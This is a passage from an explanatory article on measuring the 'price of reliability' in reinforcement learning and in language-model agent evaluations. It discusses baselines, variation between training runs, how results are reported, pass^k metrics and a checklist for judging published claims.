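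The last two rows show how this affects a price measured in steps. An agent that may lose up to 7 can leave by the shortest route, while one that must not lose anything has to take a longer one. The best policies for these two requirements differ by 2 steps. The trained agents differ by 2.5 steps with the lighter penalty and 6.1 with the heavier one, although the grid and the requirements are the same.

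In another of their experiments, the problem may have been the baseline. The agent made three moves, each to the right or down. Moving right every time gave a reward of 1 per move, and moving down every time gave 1.5 or nothing per move with equal probability. The best average return is 2.99, but the agent set to be almost risk-neutral averaged 2.6. Ávila Pires and colleagues attribute the gap to approximation errors, though the best average is within their margin of 0.485.

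Taking that baseline at face value would hide most of the price of aiming for a high return. A return of 4.4 or more requires three successful moves down. The best policy for this target keeps moving down until it misses a payment, then maximises its average return, and it earns 2.43 on average. The true price is therefore 0.56, but measured from 2.6 it would be 0.17.

If a reliable policy beats the baseline on average by more than sampling error can explain, the baseline is not mean-optimal. Other failures are harder to detect. The analyst can test the training method on a version of the problem small enough to solve exactly, or retrain each policy starting from the other to see whether either improves. If the analyst has trained policies for several thresholds, the one with the highest average return on fresh episodes may be a better baseline than the policy trained for that purpose.

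### Variation between episodes and between training runs

Training the same agent again with different random numbers may produce a different policy. Chan and colleagues separate this variation between training runs from the variation between episodes of one fixed policy. For each, they measure the spread of the middle half of results and the average of the worst results.

Chan and colleagues tested five algorithms on simulated robots, with 30 training runs per task and 30 episodes for each finished policy. The two algorithms with the best median performance, SAC and TD3, ranked relatively poorly on variation between episodes of a fixed policy. This does not show how much average return is given up for reliability, because they tuned all the algorithms for final performance and measured how much results vary, not how often they reach a minimum.

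A confidence interval for the performance of one trained policy only has to account for variation between episodes, but an interval for a training method also has to account for variation between training runs. Suppose that average trip time has a standard deviation of 2 minutes across trained policies, and that single trips under one policy have a standard deviation of 13.3 minutes. With ten training runs and 1,000 trips from each, the 95% margin on the method's average is about 1.5 minutes. Treating the 10,000 trips as independent would give a margin of only 0.3 minutes. Even an unlimited number of trips from each run would leave a margin of 1.4 minutes, so reducing it substantially requires more training runs.

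Averaging reliability over training runs can also mislead. If nine trained policies always meet the threshold and the tenth never does, the average is 90%, although no policy is 90% reliable. A report should give each run's reliability, or at least the lowest.

### What the published formats reveal

Papers report the relation between average return and reliability in several ways, and some do not give enough information to calculate the price.

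| Format | Shows | Leaves out | Gives the price? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum-probability curve | The best attainable chance at every threshold | Average returns, and which policy lies behind each point | No, only limits on it |
| Tail curves of two policies | Each policy's chance of meeting every threshold | Whether either policy is the best of its kind | Yes, if they are the right two policies |
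| Trade-off curve at one threshold | The highest average at each level of reliability | Other thresholds, and how badly failures miss | Yes, as the drop between its two ends |
| Table over thresholds | The price and the best chance at each threshold listed | Compromises between the two extremes | Yes |

Corlay and Sibel plot simulated tail curves for two can-collecting robots and state both average returns. The difference between these averages is not the price of reliability because, as shown earlier, waiting is not the reliable policy with the highest average return.

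If a report doesn't state the average times, readers can calculate them from complete tail curves. For example, driving takes 21 minutes on 20% of trips, 31 minutes on 70%, and 71 minutes on 10%. The on-time curve shows the share of trips completed within each length of time, and the area above it equals the average time, which is 21 + 10 × 0.8 + 40 × 0.1 = 33 minutes. If the plot stopped at 60 minutes, the area for driving would be only 31.9, while the area for the train would stay at about 37.3. The price of reliability would then appear to be 5.4 minutes instead of 4.3.

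A trade-off curve of average return against reliability gives the most information to a reader whose threshold is fixed. The points on an estimated curve also need to be re-estimated on fresh episodes, because picking the best of many noisy points favors lucky ones at every level of reliability. A table with a row for each threshold suits a reader who is unsure which threshold to use. Listing both averages in each row, along with the price, lets the reader check the subtraction.

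### Average scores and repeated success in AI agents

Agents based on language models can succeed at a task once and fail at it the next time, so several studies from 2026 run each task repeatedly. They report pass@1, the average success rate of a single attempt, alongside pass^k, the chance that k attempts at the same task all succeed. *SWE Atlas* (2026) does this for coding agents with three attempts per task, and *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) uses ten runs of 500 tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) instead measures consistency, including how much an agent's costs vary. Consistency alone does not make an agent reliable in the sense of meeting a minimum, since an agent that fails every time is also consistent.

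*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund, and ran each task 20 times. The best model, Claude Opus 5, succeeded in 66.5% of attempts and completed 47.5% of tasks all 20 times. If every task had the same 66.5% chance of success, the model would have succeeded all 20 times on only about 0.03% of tasks, so its failures are concentrated in certain tasks.

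For their intervals, Li and colleagues resample whole tasks and keep the 20 attempts at each task together. This gives a standard error of 1.9 percentage points for Claude Opus 5. Treating all 10,140 attempts as independent would have given about 0.5 points, because it ignores the similarity between attempts at the same task.

These results don't give a useful price. For single pass-or-fail attempts, the price is always zero. An analyst could count 20 attempts at a task as one episode and require all of them to succeed. But if the attempts are independent, raising the chance of success on a task improves both pass@1 and pass^20. The two measures conflict only when an agent has to do worse on some tasks to do better on others. For example, an agent that succeeds half the time on every task has a higher average than one that always completes 45% of tasks and always fails the others, but it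 will almost never succeed 20 times in a row on any given task. Li and colleagues trained some models further, but for success on single attempts, so they had no policy optimised for repeated success.

*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, because it gives agents graded scores and passes them on a task only if they score above 0.75. It ran each task three times. The table shows the two leading models on the 199 tasks that all 14 models attempted.

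| Model | Average score | Passed at least once | Passed all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.4 | 82.9% | 67.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.4 | 82.4% | 70.4% |

Someone who chose Opus for its consistency would give up 1 point of average score and gain 2.6 percentage points in repeated success, or five tasks. It is also unclear which model is more likely to pass on a single run. Tasks passed on some but not all of the three runs could have been passed once or twice, so the single-run pass rate is between 74.4% and 78.4% for Opus and between 72.8% and 77.9% for Sonnet.

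The 1-point difference is not a price of reliability either, because it compares two models that happened to be available, and neither is known to have the highest possible average or the best possible chance of passing. To estimate a price, researchers could train or instruct one model in two ways, once for the highest average score and once for the best chance of scoring above 0.75. They would then run both versions on the same new tasks and report each version's average score and single-run pass rate. It would also be worth checking how the results depend on the threshold, as Ye and colleagues did. Moving it between 0.70 and 0.80 left their ranking by repeated success largely unchanged.

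### A model results table

The table below shows the expected results of 1,000 separate trips under each policy for the commute with a 40-minute limit. A trip of exactly 40 minutes counts as on time.

| | Fastest on average: drive | Most reliable: train, wait once, then go home and drive | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (minutes) | 33.0 ± 0.8 | 37.3 ± 0.1 | 4.3 ± 0.8 (the price) |
| On-time arrivals | 90.0% (88.0–91.8%) | 99.9% (99.4–99.997%) | 9.9 ± 1.9 points |
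| Late arrivals | 100 | 1 | 99 fewer |
| Average lateness when late (minutes) | 31 | 38 | 7 more |

The price per percentage point is 0.43 minutes, with a margin of about 0.16. Treating the price and the gain in reliability as independent would give a margin of 0.12, which is too small. A sample with unusually many traffic jams raises the average driving time, which lowers the price, and also makes driving look less reliable, which raises the gain. Both errors lower the ratio. Resampling whole trips and recalculating the ratio each time accounts for this.

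For trained policies, the table should also give the number of training runs and the range of results across them. If an exact value is available for any entry, such as the best attainable reliability, the table should show it beside the estimate.

### Judging a published claim

- Does the claim state the threshold, say whether a return exactly equal to it counts as success, and confirm that the authors chose it before seeing the results?
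- Does it give the average return and the reliability of both policies, with the loss in stated units?
- Is there evidence that the baseline has the highest attainable average, and not just that it was the standard method?
- Is there evidence that the reliable policy reaches the highest attainable probability, and that it is the best earner among the policies that do?
- Did both policies have the same information and the same freedom to react?
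- Did the authors score the policies on episodes that played no part in training or selecting them?
- How many failures did they observe? If there were none in n episodes, is the claimed failure rate at least 3/n?
- Do the intervals reflect the number of training runs or tasks, or only the number of episodes?
- How much does the price change at nearby thresholds, or at a slightly lower level of reliability?
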